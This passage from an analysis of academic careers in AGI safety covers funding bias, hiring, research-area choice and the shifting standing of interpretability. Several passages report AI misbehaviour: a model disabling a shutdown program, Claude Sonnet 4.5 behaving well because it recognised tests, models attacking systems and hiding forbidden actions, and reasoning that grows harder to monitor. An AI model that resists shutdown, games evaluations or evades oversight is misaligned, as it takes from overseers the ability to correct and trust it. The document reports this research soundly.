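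Doubt about the field can also discourage students from working with a professor. This was a plausible worry in 2022 but is much less so now. A student who hears from other faculty that a subject is fringe will probably choose another adviser. Doctoral students do much of the work in a computer science lab, so a professor with fewer of them produces fewer papers, wins fewer grants and can then support fewer students. But "Academia is not hurting for students," Naomi Saphra told Transformer. Keeping them may be harder than recruiting them, since a doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

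### What happens to unconventional research in general

Scepticism could plausibly harm careers through hiring, publication and tenure, but the harm isn't necessarily large. The closest measurements come from studies of novel or interdisciplinary research in other fields, which support the general worry but complicate some of the details.

The best of them, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), is an experiment run in part of a grant competition at an American medical school. It recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease in question, and randomly assigned each of them about 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

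Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. Evaluators with the closest expertise scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those with the most distant expertise. Because evaluators were assigned at random, closeness to the subject must have caused the gap. The researchers think experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, and they found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

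In the medical school experiment, outsiders judged the work more generously than insiders did, so the common view that candidates suffer when outsiders judge their work may be wrong or at least incomplete. However, those outsiders had no reason to doubt that the disease existed, while a sceptical reviewer of AGI safety may doubt that the problem exists at all. The experiment shows how distance from a field affects judgements of whether a study is good, but not how it affects judgements of whether there is anything to study.

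The result on novelty is more relevant to the question but less certain. To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. Most of this penalty came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and at the low end a little more novelty raised the score. But nobody can assign novelty at random, so the estimate depends on statistical controls for factors such as the applicant's publication record and the topic. Without controls, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also admit that the very novel proposals may have been worse.

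A larger study looked at proposals that cross disciplines, as much AGI safety research does when it draws on philosophy, economics or law. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 applications, funded or not, to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to divide their project by percentage among 1,238 official research fields. Bromham and colleagues used a measure of biodiversity to convert these percentages into a score from 0, for a project in a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields.

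Their fitted curve puts the chance of funding at about 20.5% for an interdisciplinarity score of 0, 17.4% for a score of 0.5 and 14.7% for a score of 1. The penalty appeared in nearly every discipline and remained after they allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university. They could not establish its cause. Panels may lack anyone able to judge the whole proposal, or interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused on average. The finding applies to AGI safety research that spans distant fields, so a machine-learning professor who studies why models ignore instructions, and is therefore applying within one discipline, should expect no such penalty.

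The finding most relevant to tenure is about timing. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked the 15-year record of 661,643 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. Only 11% of papers met this test. They classed the top 1% in each subject, ranked by novelty, as highly novel.

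Over fifteen years, highly novel papers drew more citations on average than comparable conventional papers, but their results varied more. Their odds of ending up among the most cited 1% in their subject were 57% higher, and their odds of landing in the least cited tenth, rather than the middle, were 15% higher. Recognition came late and mostly from other fields. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first couple of years. In their own field this disadvantage lasted seven years and never turned into a clear advantage, while in other fields their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher over the full period. They also appeared in journals with an impact factor (how often a journal's recent papers get cited) about 17% below what Wang and colleagues expected for papers of their kind. Novel papers also spend longer in the editorial process, according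 to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022).

With a tenure clock of five to seven years, a paper from a professor's third year has two to four years to gather citations before the committee meets. The evaluation letters come from the professor's own field, which is the slowest to recognise novel work. Somebody could therefore do research that other disciplines will eventually value and still look mediocre when the committee decides.

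It is uncertain how much of this applies to machine learning today. The field moves far faster than science did in 2001, so the delays are probably shorter. More importantly, Wang and colleagues measured how unusually papers combined their sources, not how unpopular their subjects were. A technically conventional paper about a danger most readers think imaginary would get a novelty score of zero, and a clever new method for a popular problem might score highly and face no scepticism.

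Penalties like these also make it hard to know what went wrong in a particular case. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of the same proposal agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A researcher whose grant application is rejected may blame colleagues' doubts about AGI when the real cause was an unlucky draw of reviewers, and can just as easily make the reverse mistake. Either way, the rejection can have lasting effects, since applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects.

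### Costs that people pay in advance

Scepticism probably has a larger effect by deterring people from AGI safety research than by causing rejections. Rejections leave a record, but there is none of the doctoral students who privately decide that the subject would ruin an academic career and pick another. A low number of failed tenure cases would therefore be poor evidence of tolerance, because the people at risk of rejection may never have entered the field.

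Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, measured this kind of avoidance among public health researchers. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a handful of federal grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour. A staff member then accidentally sent the National Institutes of Health a list naming 157 researchers. The agency reviewed the grants, defended them all and cut none. Three years later Kempner surveyed the researchers involved, and 82 of 162 replied.

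In later applications, half of the researchers (51%) had removed words that might attract attention. One who studied sex workers, for example, now described them as "women at risk". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Four changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of those left academic research. Yet only about a third thought the controversy had made them less likely to get funded. Many seem to have felt safe because they were censoring themselves. About a tenth felt only pride at being on the list, though some of them also changed their applications.

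Politicians had singled out these researchers by name, which is much more frightening than a colleague's scepticism, and those most affected may have been the most likely to reply. The percentages therefore can't be applied to AGI safety. But the researchers changed their work even though none of them lost a grant because of the attack, and that finding does apply.

Academics also fear ostracism more than dismissal. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* asked professors what would happen if they openly shared their own views on controversial empirical questions. On average, they rated their concern about being ostracised by peers at 55 out of 100 and about being fired at 18. Professors without tenure were not significantly more worried about dismissal than those with it. Those questions were morally charged in a way that AGI safety usually isn't, so an AI researcher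 with an odd interest may risk ridicule more than outrage. Tenure may not free people as much as they expect, because associate professors still need their senior colleagues' votes for the next promotion, as Peters (2007) argued in *Tenure is fine, but rank is sublime*.

People who avoid AGI safety because they fear it will hurt their careers never find out whether it would have. A student who relies on an adviser's memories of 2016 could easily overestimate the career risk.

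### How nanotechnology lost its neighbours

Doubt among scientists in neighbouring fields can also become entrenched enough to affect a whole field, and molecular nanotechnology is the usual cautionary example. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines, called assemblers, that would bond atoms together one by one and could build almost anything physically possible. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy examined what became of the idea, partly to learn how a field concerned with the risks of advanced AI might grow. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) describes a dispute that escalated in stages.

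Drexler and other early advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and got a lot of press. Chemists, the scientists whose help they most needed, resented seeing an idea with no experimental backing get more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in large sums. The advocates made this worse by being dismissive about mainstream chemistry, and the chemists then worked to keep them out. When the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Drexler and put the money into more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. That work is most of what people now call nanotechnology, which made the name respectable but not the original subject.

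Muehlhauser says the quarrel may have made little difference. Molecular nanotechnology may have stayed small because assemblers are not feasible, in which case the chemists were right and more tact would not have helped. The question was still open enough for Open Philanthropy (2014) to interview a scientist about it nearly thirty years after Drexler's proposal. In a neighbouring field, Ned Seeman spent about twenty years building small structures out of DNA. The structures were real and impressive, though they had no practical use, and many other groups joined in when the techniques became good enough in the early 2000s. Seeman had chosen a more tractable problem, so comparing the two fields can't separate the effect of tact from the effect of having results.

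AGI safety began with several of the same habits as Drexler's nanotechnology. It had a popular following before it had experiments, and MIRI's communication put off some of the researchers it needed. It has since avoided the worst of what happened to Drexler, mainly because AI systems began to do some of the things its early writers had described, whereas no one has built the assemblers that chemists doubted. It is harder to rule out that the established field will keep the name "AGI safety" and change what it refers to, as happened with nanotechnology.

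### Who is hiring

Universities are giving permanent-track jobs to people from the field, which is some of the strongest evidence that the stigma has faded. Transformer describes Saphra as an incoming professor at Boston University. Stephen Casper has a new tenure-track post in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, even though he supports a pause in AI development and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%. He gave that estimate in a 2026 interview with Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, and said that he came to the subject in 2018 by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

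Casper's case may not generalise to other safety researchers. He finished his doctorate at MIT with 61 papers listed on Google Scholar and about 5,000 citations, a record that would interest most departments whatever the subject, though the citations do suggest that a safety researcher's audience is no longer tiny. His technical work involves tampering with a model's internal workings to test and strengthen its safeguards, an approach familiar to security researchers. Harvard also hired him to a school of public policy, where his colleagues will judge him partly on governance. He is also a poor representative of alignment research, because he wants work on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals to stop.

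Job advertisements show what is open to less exceptional candidates, and several use the field's own terms. A postdoctoral advertisement on the AAAI job board listed "safety and alignment" in generative AI first among its topics, and candidates were expected to have papers at venues such as NeurIPS and ICML. The University of Oxford sought a research assistant for projects on "AI technical safety". University of California, Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a one-year post in AI safety research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with a salary of $124,200 to $156,000.

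All three are junior or temporary. Advertisements for tenure-track jobs tend to use older vocabulary. The University of Georgia advertised for an assistant professor with an emphasis on "AI Security". In *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, for posts starting in autumn 2026, the University of Arizona sought expertise in AI-driven cybersecurity or in trustworthiness, explainability or fairness. The University of California, Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* came closest, listing among its topics the interpretability and controllability of AI systems and "security, privacy and safety for AI".

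Binghamton University's advertisement *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* includes the heading "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", which covers adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection and secure systems. The neighbouring topics are online harms and misinformation. A candidate who studies whether models scheme against their developers could apply, perhaps under "adversarial AI", but the committee might be looking for a quite different kind of researcher. The word "nanotechnology" was taken over in a similar way, although the change is smaller here because AI safety has always included ordinary harms.

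Seven advertisements are too few to establish a pattern across hundreds of departments, but they fit the idea that universities readily host AGI safety research on short contracts, often with outside funding, and are more cautious about commitments that could last thirty years.

### Why acceptance may not spread

A subject can be fashionable at Harvard and Berkeley and still puzzle a department of fifteen people elsewhere. Large departments can hire a specialist whom only two or three colleagues fully understand, while a small one may hire once in several years and need someone who can teach the security course, supervise a range of students and be useful to the rest of the faculty. A candidate in AGI safety may therefore lose to someone whose work more of the committee can follow, even without meeting any hostility.

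Departments also change slowly, because tenured professors stay for decades. Many of those voting on hiring and tenure in 2026 formed their view of AGI safety when the field consisted mostly of forum posts and thought experiments. In a leading department that has hired several AGI safety researchers, professors will have heard about newer evidence informally from these colleagues. In other departments, a single applicant may have to present that evidence in an interview to people who haven't thought about the subject since 2015.

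Outside letters can offset scepticism within a department. A favourable letter from Berkeley, for example, can reassure a dean at a university where nobody works on AGI safety. As more safety researchers get tenure at well-known universities, more people will be able to write such letters, which may help isolated researchers more than any change in their immediate colleagues' views.

So far, the good news is limited to hiring. Someone who starts on the tenure track in autumn 2026 will normally come up for tenure between 2031 and 2033, and the committee will judge their work in light of how AI has developed by then.

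## Which research areas are safer to pursue in a sceptical department?

A researcher on the tenure track in 2026 can't know what a committee will think of AGI in 2032, so it is safer to choose a subject whose value doesn't depend on the committee's view. In most computer science departments, robustness and interpretability are among the safest choices, and agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised decision-makers, is the riskiest. This ranking covers only career risk, and people who worry about AGI disagree sharply about which areas do much to prevent a catastrophe.

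### What makes an area safe

Scepticism about AGI harms careers mainly through reviews, outside letters and citation counts, so a safer area has many researchers who will review, write letters about and cite the work whatever they think of AGI. It has conferences or journals that committees already respect, and enough specialists for editors to find independent referees. Several kinds of funder support it, so losing one donor won't close a lab. Its experiments run on computers a university can afford, and its projects produce publishable results within a grant of about three years.

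The results should also be useful to someone who thinks AGI will never arrive. This condition is probably the most important because the others tend to follow from it. If hospitals and carmakers want a result, there will be money, specialists and venues for it.

Computing power has become the hardest condition to meet. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train a language model, but a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000, according to Transformer. That rules out research that involves training such models, but not research on smaller models or on models that anyone can download.

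A research area can be safe for a career but do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Strong commercial demand can cause both, because companies that badly want a result will probably get it with or without one more doctoral student.

### Critch's scores

The AI researcher Andrew Critch based much of a 2020 ranking on that idea. The ranking covers ten existing research areas and was meant for students and researchers who wanted to switch to work on existential risk. He gave scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective.

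| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with conditions unlike those in training) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
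| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Helpfulness is the extent to which further work in an area would reduce the risk of something as bad as human extinction, allowing for any harm the work might do. Educational value is how much a researcher learns about such risks by working in the area. Neglect is how little attention the area gets relative to its importance. None of the three scores measures how safe an area is for a career.

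Critch's helpfulness scores rest on a theory about how technical research affects politics. He expects the public and governments to eventually make demands of AI companies, such as that their systems be fair or not endanger everyone. A company can more easily dismiss such a demand as impossible if the technique for meeting it is ten years away than if computer scientists have already published one. So Critch favours areas that would help society hold companies and their systems to account, and gives low scores to areas that companies will pay for anyway.

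Critch gave robustness a score of 1 because he expected progress mainly to bring products to market sooner. Companies have every incentive to fund the work, since they can't sell a product that fails whenever conditions change. Preference learning also got 1, because its most likely use is to model consumers well enough to sell them things. He extended the argument to alignment as a whole, saying that better alignment would hasten the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He posted this on the Alignment Forum with some trepidation.

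Interpretability scores 8. It helps developers judge what they have built, and it might let rival companies or governments inspect one another's systems and gain enough trust to cooperate. Critch thought this second use could turn out to be the most important. He also called interpretability a "robustly safe and valuable career move" for new AI researchers.

Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, the highest educational score in the table. The area covers decision theory, game theory and the study of reasoners with limited computing power. Critch thought it was the best area for exposing faulty assumptions about how to make AI safe, but warned that a deep understanding of decisions could help advertisers manipulate people or help someone build a powerful decision-making system with the wrong aims.

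One of his calculations shows why he cared about such basic questions. Suppose people carry out some operation with AI a million times and want to be just 55% sure that it never causes a disaster. If failures are independent, each operation must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe, because that probability multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. The requirement is much looser if the operations would all fail for the same reason, but nobody would know that without understanding why they fail.

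### What other researchers objected to

One of the sharpest objections came from a forum reader who shared Critch's aim but questioned his low score for robustness. Critch was in effect assuming that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed standard of reliability, so better techniques would lead to earlier releases but not more reliable systems. The commenter thought it more plausible that companies trade reliability off against other qualities, such as speed, so better techniques would make systems more reliable and perhaps a little slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor.

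Neither side offered data, but later events slightly support the commenter's view. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Companies that cared almost only about reliability would presumably have waited longer before deploying such models. But a fixed, low standard would also explain these facts.

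The commenter argued that alignment reduces the danger directly, whatever it does to release dates, because a system is less likely to do something very competently that nobody wants if developers can control what it tries to do. Critch accepted that individual systems might go wrong but considered other failures more likely. In his view, giving everybody a loyal and capable assistant doesn't make society any better at surviving and may intensify competition between the assistants' owners.

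Another reader objected to Critch's faith in public demands, arguing that established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that keep competitors out, and that voters sometimes want to regulate things they don't understand. Critch disagreed with this analysis but agreed that researchers should help meet only legitimate demands.

The scores therefore depend on which risk one fears most. Critch was thinking of a society with too many powerful systems to keep track of. Someone who mainly fears a single misaligned system should score robustness and preference learning much higher than he did. Interpretability does well on either view, which is a better reason to take it seriously than the 8 he gave it.

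### Did the neglected areas stay neglected?

Critch's forecasts are for 2030, but a count of conference papers gives an early indication. Three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, in a sense close to AGI safety, from their titles and abstracts. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

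Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of the safety papers (28%). Critch expected its neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and that seems to have happened early. Training models to behave as intended, which draws heavily on preference learning, comes second with 457 papers. This fits his forecast that preference learning would no longer be neglected at all.

Agent foundations has produced 27 papers in eight years. Critch forecast a slight improvement, from 8 to 7, and even that looks optimistic. He estimated in 2020 that about half of the world's progress in the area happened at MIRI, whose mathematics did not impress outside reviewers in 2016. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that MIRI's agent foundations work, which had ten full-time staff, closed in 2024.

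The count is a crude test because Critch's scores compare attention with importance, and counting papers doesn't measure importance. It also omits forum posts, where much of the work on agent foundations appears, and puts fairness in a separate category, so it can't test that forecast. But for someone worried about their career, accepted papers at respected conferences are the right thing to count.

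In a 2026 count, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had visible links to a known safety organisation or funder. The other five-sixths came from people who were outside the field's usual circle, or at least had no visible ties to it. A candidate whose work those people review and cite has a good answer to colleagues who suspect that AGI safety researchers read only their friends' work.

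### Six areas compared

Interpretability is an example of these conditions in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Imperial College London. An editor or a tenure committee can find plenty of people in such a list who are qualified to assess work in the field, although co-authors are less independent of one another than their affiliations suggest.

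Interpretability research is also useful to people who care only about better products. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, gives several examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace which inputs drove a network's answer, and used it to find an image classifier that matched or beat the best of its day. Later discoveries about how language models work internally led to better designs for other kinds of network.

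Reward learning and robustness are at least as easy to defend. Reward learning is preference learning in reinforcement learning, where the system uses its estimate of what people want as the score it trains on. A robotics group needs that score to be right for the same reason an alignment researcher does. People have worried about robustness for as long as they have built automatic machines, so most departments have somebody who can judge work on it.

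Formal verification, which Critch did not score, means trying to prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. It is an old branch of computer science with its own conferences and professors, so a department can hire someone who does it without having any opinion about AGI. The proofs used to take so much labour that few companies bothered, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to verify software at a much larger scale. That could make computers harder for a rogue AI or a human attacker to break into. It is less clear how verification would help with alignment, since a proof needs an exact specification and nobody can write one for "does what people want". Language models may also make some of the traditional work less impressive to a committee.

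Model evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and much of it needs little computing power. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind investigated a model that seemed to resist being switched off. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

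The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They then changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, and the model complied every time. A doctoral student with ordinary paid access to a model could run a similar investigation, and a sceptic could value the finding that an alarming behaviour had a mundane explanation.

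Evaluations are less reliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour was 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. An evaluation paper that didn't check for this could be badly wrong, and a test that works on one model may fail on the next.

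In the table, italics mark an editorial judgement. The scores are Critch's.

| Area | How safe for a career? | Helpfulness score, 2020 | How much could it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | *Very safe: old venues, many reviewers, commercial demand* | 1 | *Moderately, if the danger is a system that goes wrong in conditions nobody tested* |
| Interpretability | *Safe, but crowded and quick to change* | 8 | *Substantially, if it can catch what tests miss* |
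| Reward learning | *Very safe: any reinforcement-learning group can judge it* | 1 | *Substantially, if the danger is a system with the wrong goal* |
| Formal verification | *Safe where a department has a group in it, less so elsewhere* | Not scored | *Moderately through computer security, little through alignment so far* |
| Evaluation of models | *Fairly safe: cheap and quick, but results date fast* | Not scored | *Substantially as a warning, but not as a cure* |
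| Agent foundations | *Risky: few reviewers, venues or jobs* | 3 | *Impossible to say: it may prove essential or irrelevant* |

These ratings are for a typical computer science department. A department with a strong group in logic or economic theory might reasonably rate agent foundations well above evaluations, which can look like product testing to a theorist.

### Reward design or agent foundations?

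Consider a first-year doctoral student in reinforcement learning who worries about AGI and whose adviser doesn't. The student is choosing between two thesis topics.

Reward design is one of the safer areas. A student would train agents on scores that differ slightly from what the designer wanted, measure how often the agents exploit the difference, and look for ways to prevent it. The student's adviser can supervise this work and has colleagues elsewhere who can write recommendation letters about it. The first paper might take a year and could go to NeurIPS or ICML. Even if AGI is never built, the student will have learned how to prevent systems such as warehouse robots from exploiting flaws in their scoring.

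The other topic is a problem in agent foundations, such as how an agent should reason when its own computing power limits what it can work out. The adviser might find the mathematics sound but not know whether it matters. A theorem can take years to prove, and the attempt may fail. In 2020, Critch named Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell as doing relevant work, so the student could look for a co-adviser among people who study games and decisions. Without one, the student would depend on a small community that has lost its main employer.

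Reward design is clearly the safer choice, but a student who thinks agent foundations matters more might still consider risking it. A common plan is to build a record in reward design and switch later. The example below uses invented numbers to show when that makes sense.

Suppose a thesis takes five years, a research job afterwards lasts ten, and the chance of getting that job is 60% with a thesis on reward design and 30% with one on agent foundations. Suppose also that a year of work on reward design is worth 1 and a year on agent foundations is worth *v*. A student who writes the thesis on reward design and then switches to agent foundations can expect a total of 5 + (0.6 × 10 × *v*), or 5 + 6*v*. A student who works on agent foundations from the start can expect 5*v* + (0.3 × 10 × *v*), or 8*v*. Starting with reward design is therefore better unless a year on agent foundations is worth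 more than 2.5 times as much as a year on reward design.

That assumes the student does switch, but a new professor with a lab, grants and a reputation in reward design has many reasons not to. If only half of such people switch, the safe plan is worth 8 + 3*v*, and the direct route is better once *v* is above 1.6. Timing matters even more, because if AGI is likely to arrive within five years, the job afterwards hardly counts, and the student should work on whichever topic is more valuable now. So the argument for playing safe first is strongest for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

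An easier compromise may be to study agent foundations without writing a thesis on it. Critch rated the area much more highly for what it teaches than for what it contributes, and reading decision theory in the evenings would give a student most of that educational benefit without needing a sceptical adviser's approval.

### How interpretability's standing changed

A research area that starts as a good choice can stop being a good choice. When Critch recommended interpretability as a safe career move in 2020, hardly anyone worked on mechanistic interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

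Part of the excitement came from a discovery about neurons, the simple units that make up a network. Researchers had hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but most of the neurons they examined responded to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) dates the first big breakthrough to 2023, when researchers found that concepts seemed to correspond to combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while neurons 1 and 3 might mean "chair". There were too many combinations to list by hand, so researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It describes the model's activity at any moment as a short list of active concepts, and researchers check the list by seeing how well they can rebuild the original activity from it.

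Mechanistic interpretability quickly attracted students and funders. Submissions to a workshop on the subject rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the appeal in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. If he is right, the area had fewer independent sources of support than its size suggested.

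Popularity also damaged the reviewing. The 2026 workshop's venue had room for about 200 posters, a quarter of the number of submissions. The chairs, who are specialists, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. They also checked the reviews with AI-text detection software, which flagged half of them at least in part and 17% in full. On 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

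Detectors make mistakes, and a workshop paper carries little weight in tenure decisions. But being fashionable can evidently leave an area short of careful reviewers, a problem agent foundations has because it is unfashionable. The best work still stood out, and the same detector classed more than nine in ten of the chairs' highlighted papers as mostly or entirely human-written.

Meanwhile, the central method, sparse autoencoders, was disappointing some of the people who had invested most in it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on it. They expected a classifier built from an autoencoder's concepts to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. The method also worked poorly for making models forget things. The team concluded that they had spent too long improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, without knowing how much accuracy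 they needed or what it would be useful for.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved their interpretability work away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now planned to pick problems that matter for AGI going well, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. They still consider sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and they want some of the ambitious reverse-engineering work to continue. But they think an additional researcher, whether in a university or a company, would usually achieve more with the practical approach.

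Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He replied that researchers were making plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of how networks compute, and that really understanding a model makes it much easier to see what has gone wrong in it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods that ignore a model's insides, the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains the model. The workshop's organisers built their 2026 programme around the dispute, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

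Opinion shifted again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence about neurons that seemed to mix several jobs. In a preliminary check of a large open model, Cammarata estimated that a neuron firing in a given direction had one main job in roughly 90% of cases. An OpenAI employee called the finding perhaps a major moment in scientific history, while some interpretability researchers said it was fine. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it important but overhyped. If Cammarata is right, the ambitious programme that DeepMind's team had moved away from ten months earlier is more promising than it looked.

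On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team at Anthropic, whose enthusiasm Hendrycks had blamed for the rush, had moved over the past year from trying to explain networks fully towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now spends much of its effort investigating why models misbehave and catching misbehaviour as it happens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that fits this aim, which turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text.

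Lindsey's reasons also affect the cheap evaluations that suit university researchers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. DeepMind's team solved its shutdown puzzle by reading such reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less reliable, researchers will more often need to look inside the model, which outsiders can do only with models that developers publish.

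A student who began a thesis on sparse autoencoders in autumn 2023 would have been partway through it when DeepMind's team explained why it had deprioritised the method. The student could no longer be sure that leading companies wanted this particular method, but wouldn't necessarily have been in trouble, because the area still had large conferences, well-known professors and far more reviewers than agent foundations.

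A sceptical department may mind slow progress in interpretability less than a safety researcher would. DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five. Professors who doubt that AGI is coming have no such deadline, and they see fully explaining a neural network as a respectable scientific problem that could take thirty years. So the interpretability research that is easiest to defend in a university may now be the kind that two leading companies consider less urgent for safety. Students choosing the area may therefore have to weigh their career prospects against its effect on catastrophic risk, which they did not have to do in 2020.

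A student can reduce the risk by building a career around a community and a set of skills instead of one technique. *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) collects papers from a workshop on analysing language networks that was already in its eighth edition, including a test of how well sparse autoencoders work. A researcher who can run that kind of test has something to publish whether the method succeeds or fails. Nanda and colleagues say that skill in designing careful experiments and working with a model's internals carries over to many safety problems outside traditional interpretability. In December 2025 they recommended studying models that reason at length, because fewer people had studied these than sparse autoencoders and more was left to discover. The workshop's submissions more than doubled over the next seven months.

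## How can the work be described in the terms of an established discipline?

Researchers have to explain their work to reviewers, colleagues and funders who may not share their reasons for choosing it. Many do this by describing the work in terms their readers already use. They can change the vocabulary, the stated motive or the research question. Changing the vocabulary is usually harmless, but changing the question can leave them with a respectable paper on a problem they didn't intend to study.

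### Vocabulary, motive and question

Writers on AI safety use the term "treacherous turn" for a capable AI behaving well while people can still stop it, then turning against them. A researcher worried about this could call it "hidden functionality" in a paper for a computer-security conference. The experiments and the reason for doing them would stay the same.

The researcher could also change the stated motive and say that a company might unknowingly buy a model that criminals have tampered with. That danger is real and would justify the experiments on its own, but it isn't why the researcher is doing them.

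A reviewer who accepts the criminal threat may ask for tests against the methods criminals actually use. If the researcher agrees, the project becomes a study of tampering by people, and it may reveal little about behaviour that a model picks up by itself during training.

A change of motive tends to change the work too, because each motive makes different tests look important. The new work can still serve the original purpose. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the danger as "accidents" that result from poor design, and people who feared AGI also wanted solutions to the five problems it covered.

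### One problem written twice

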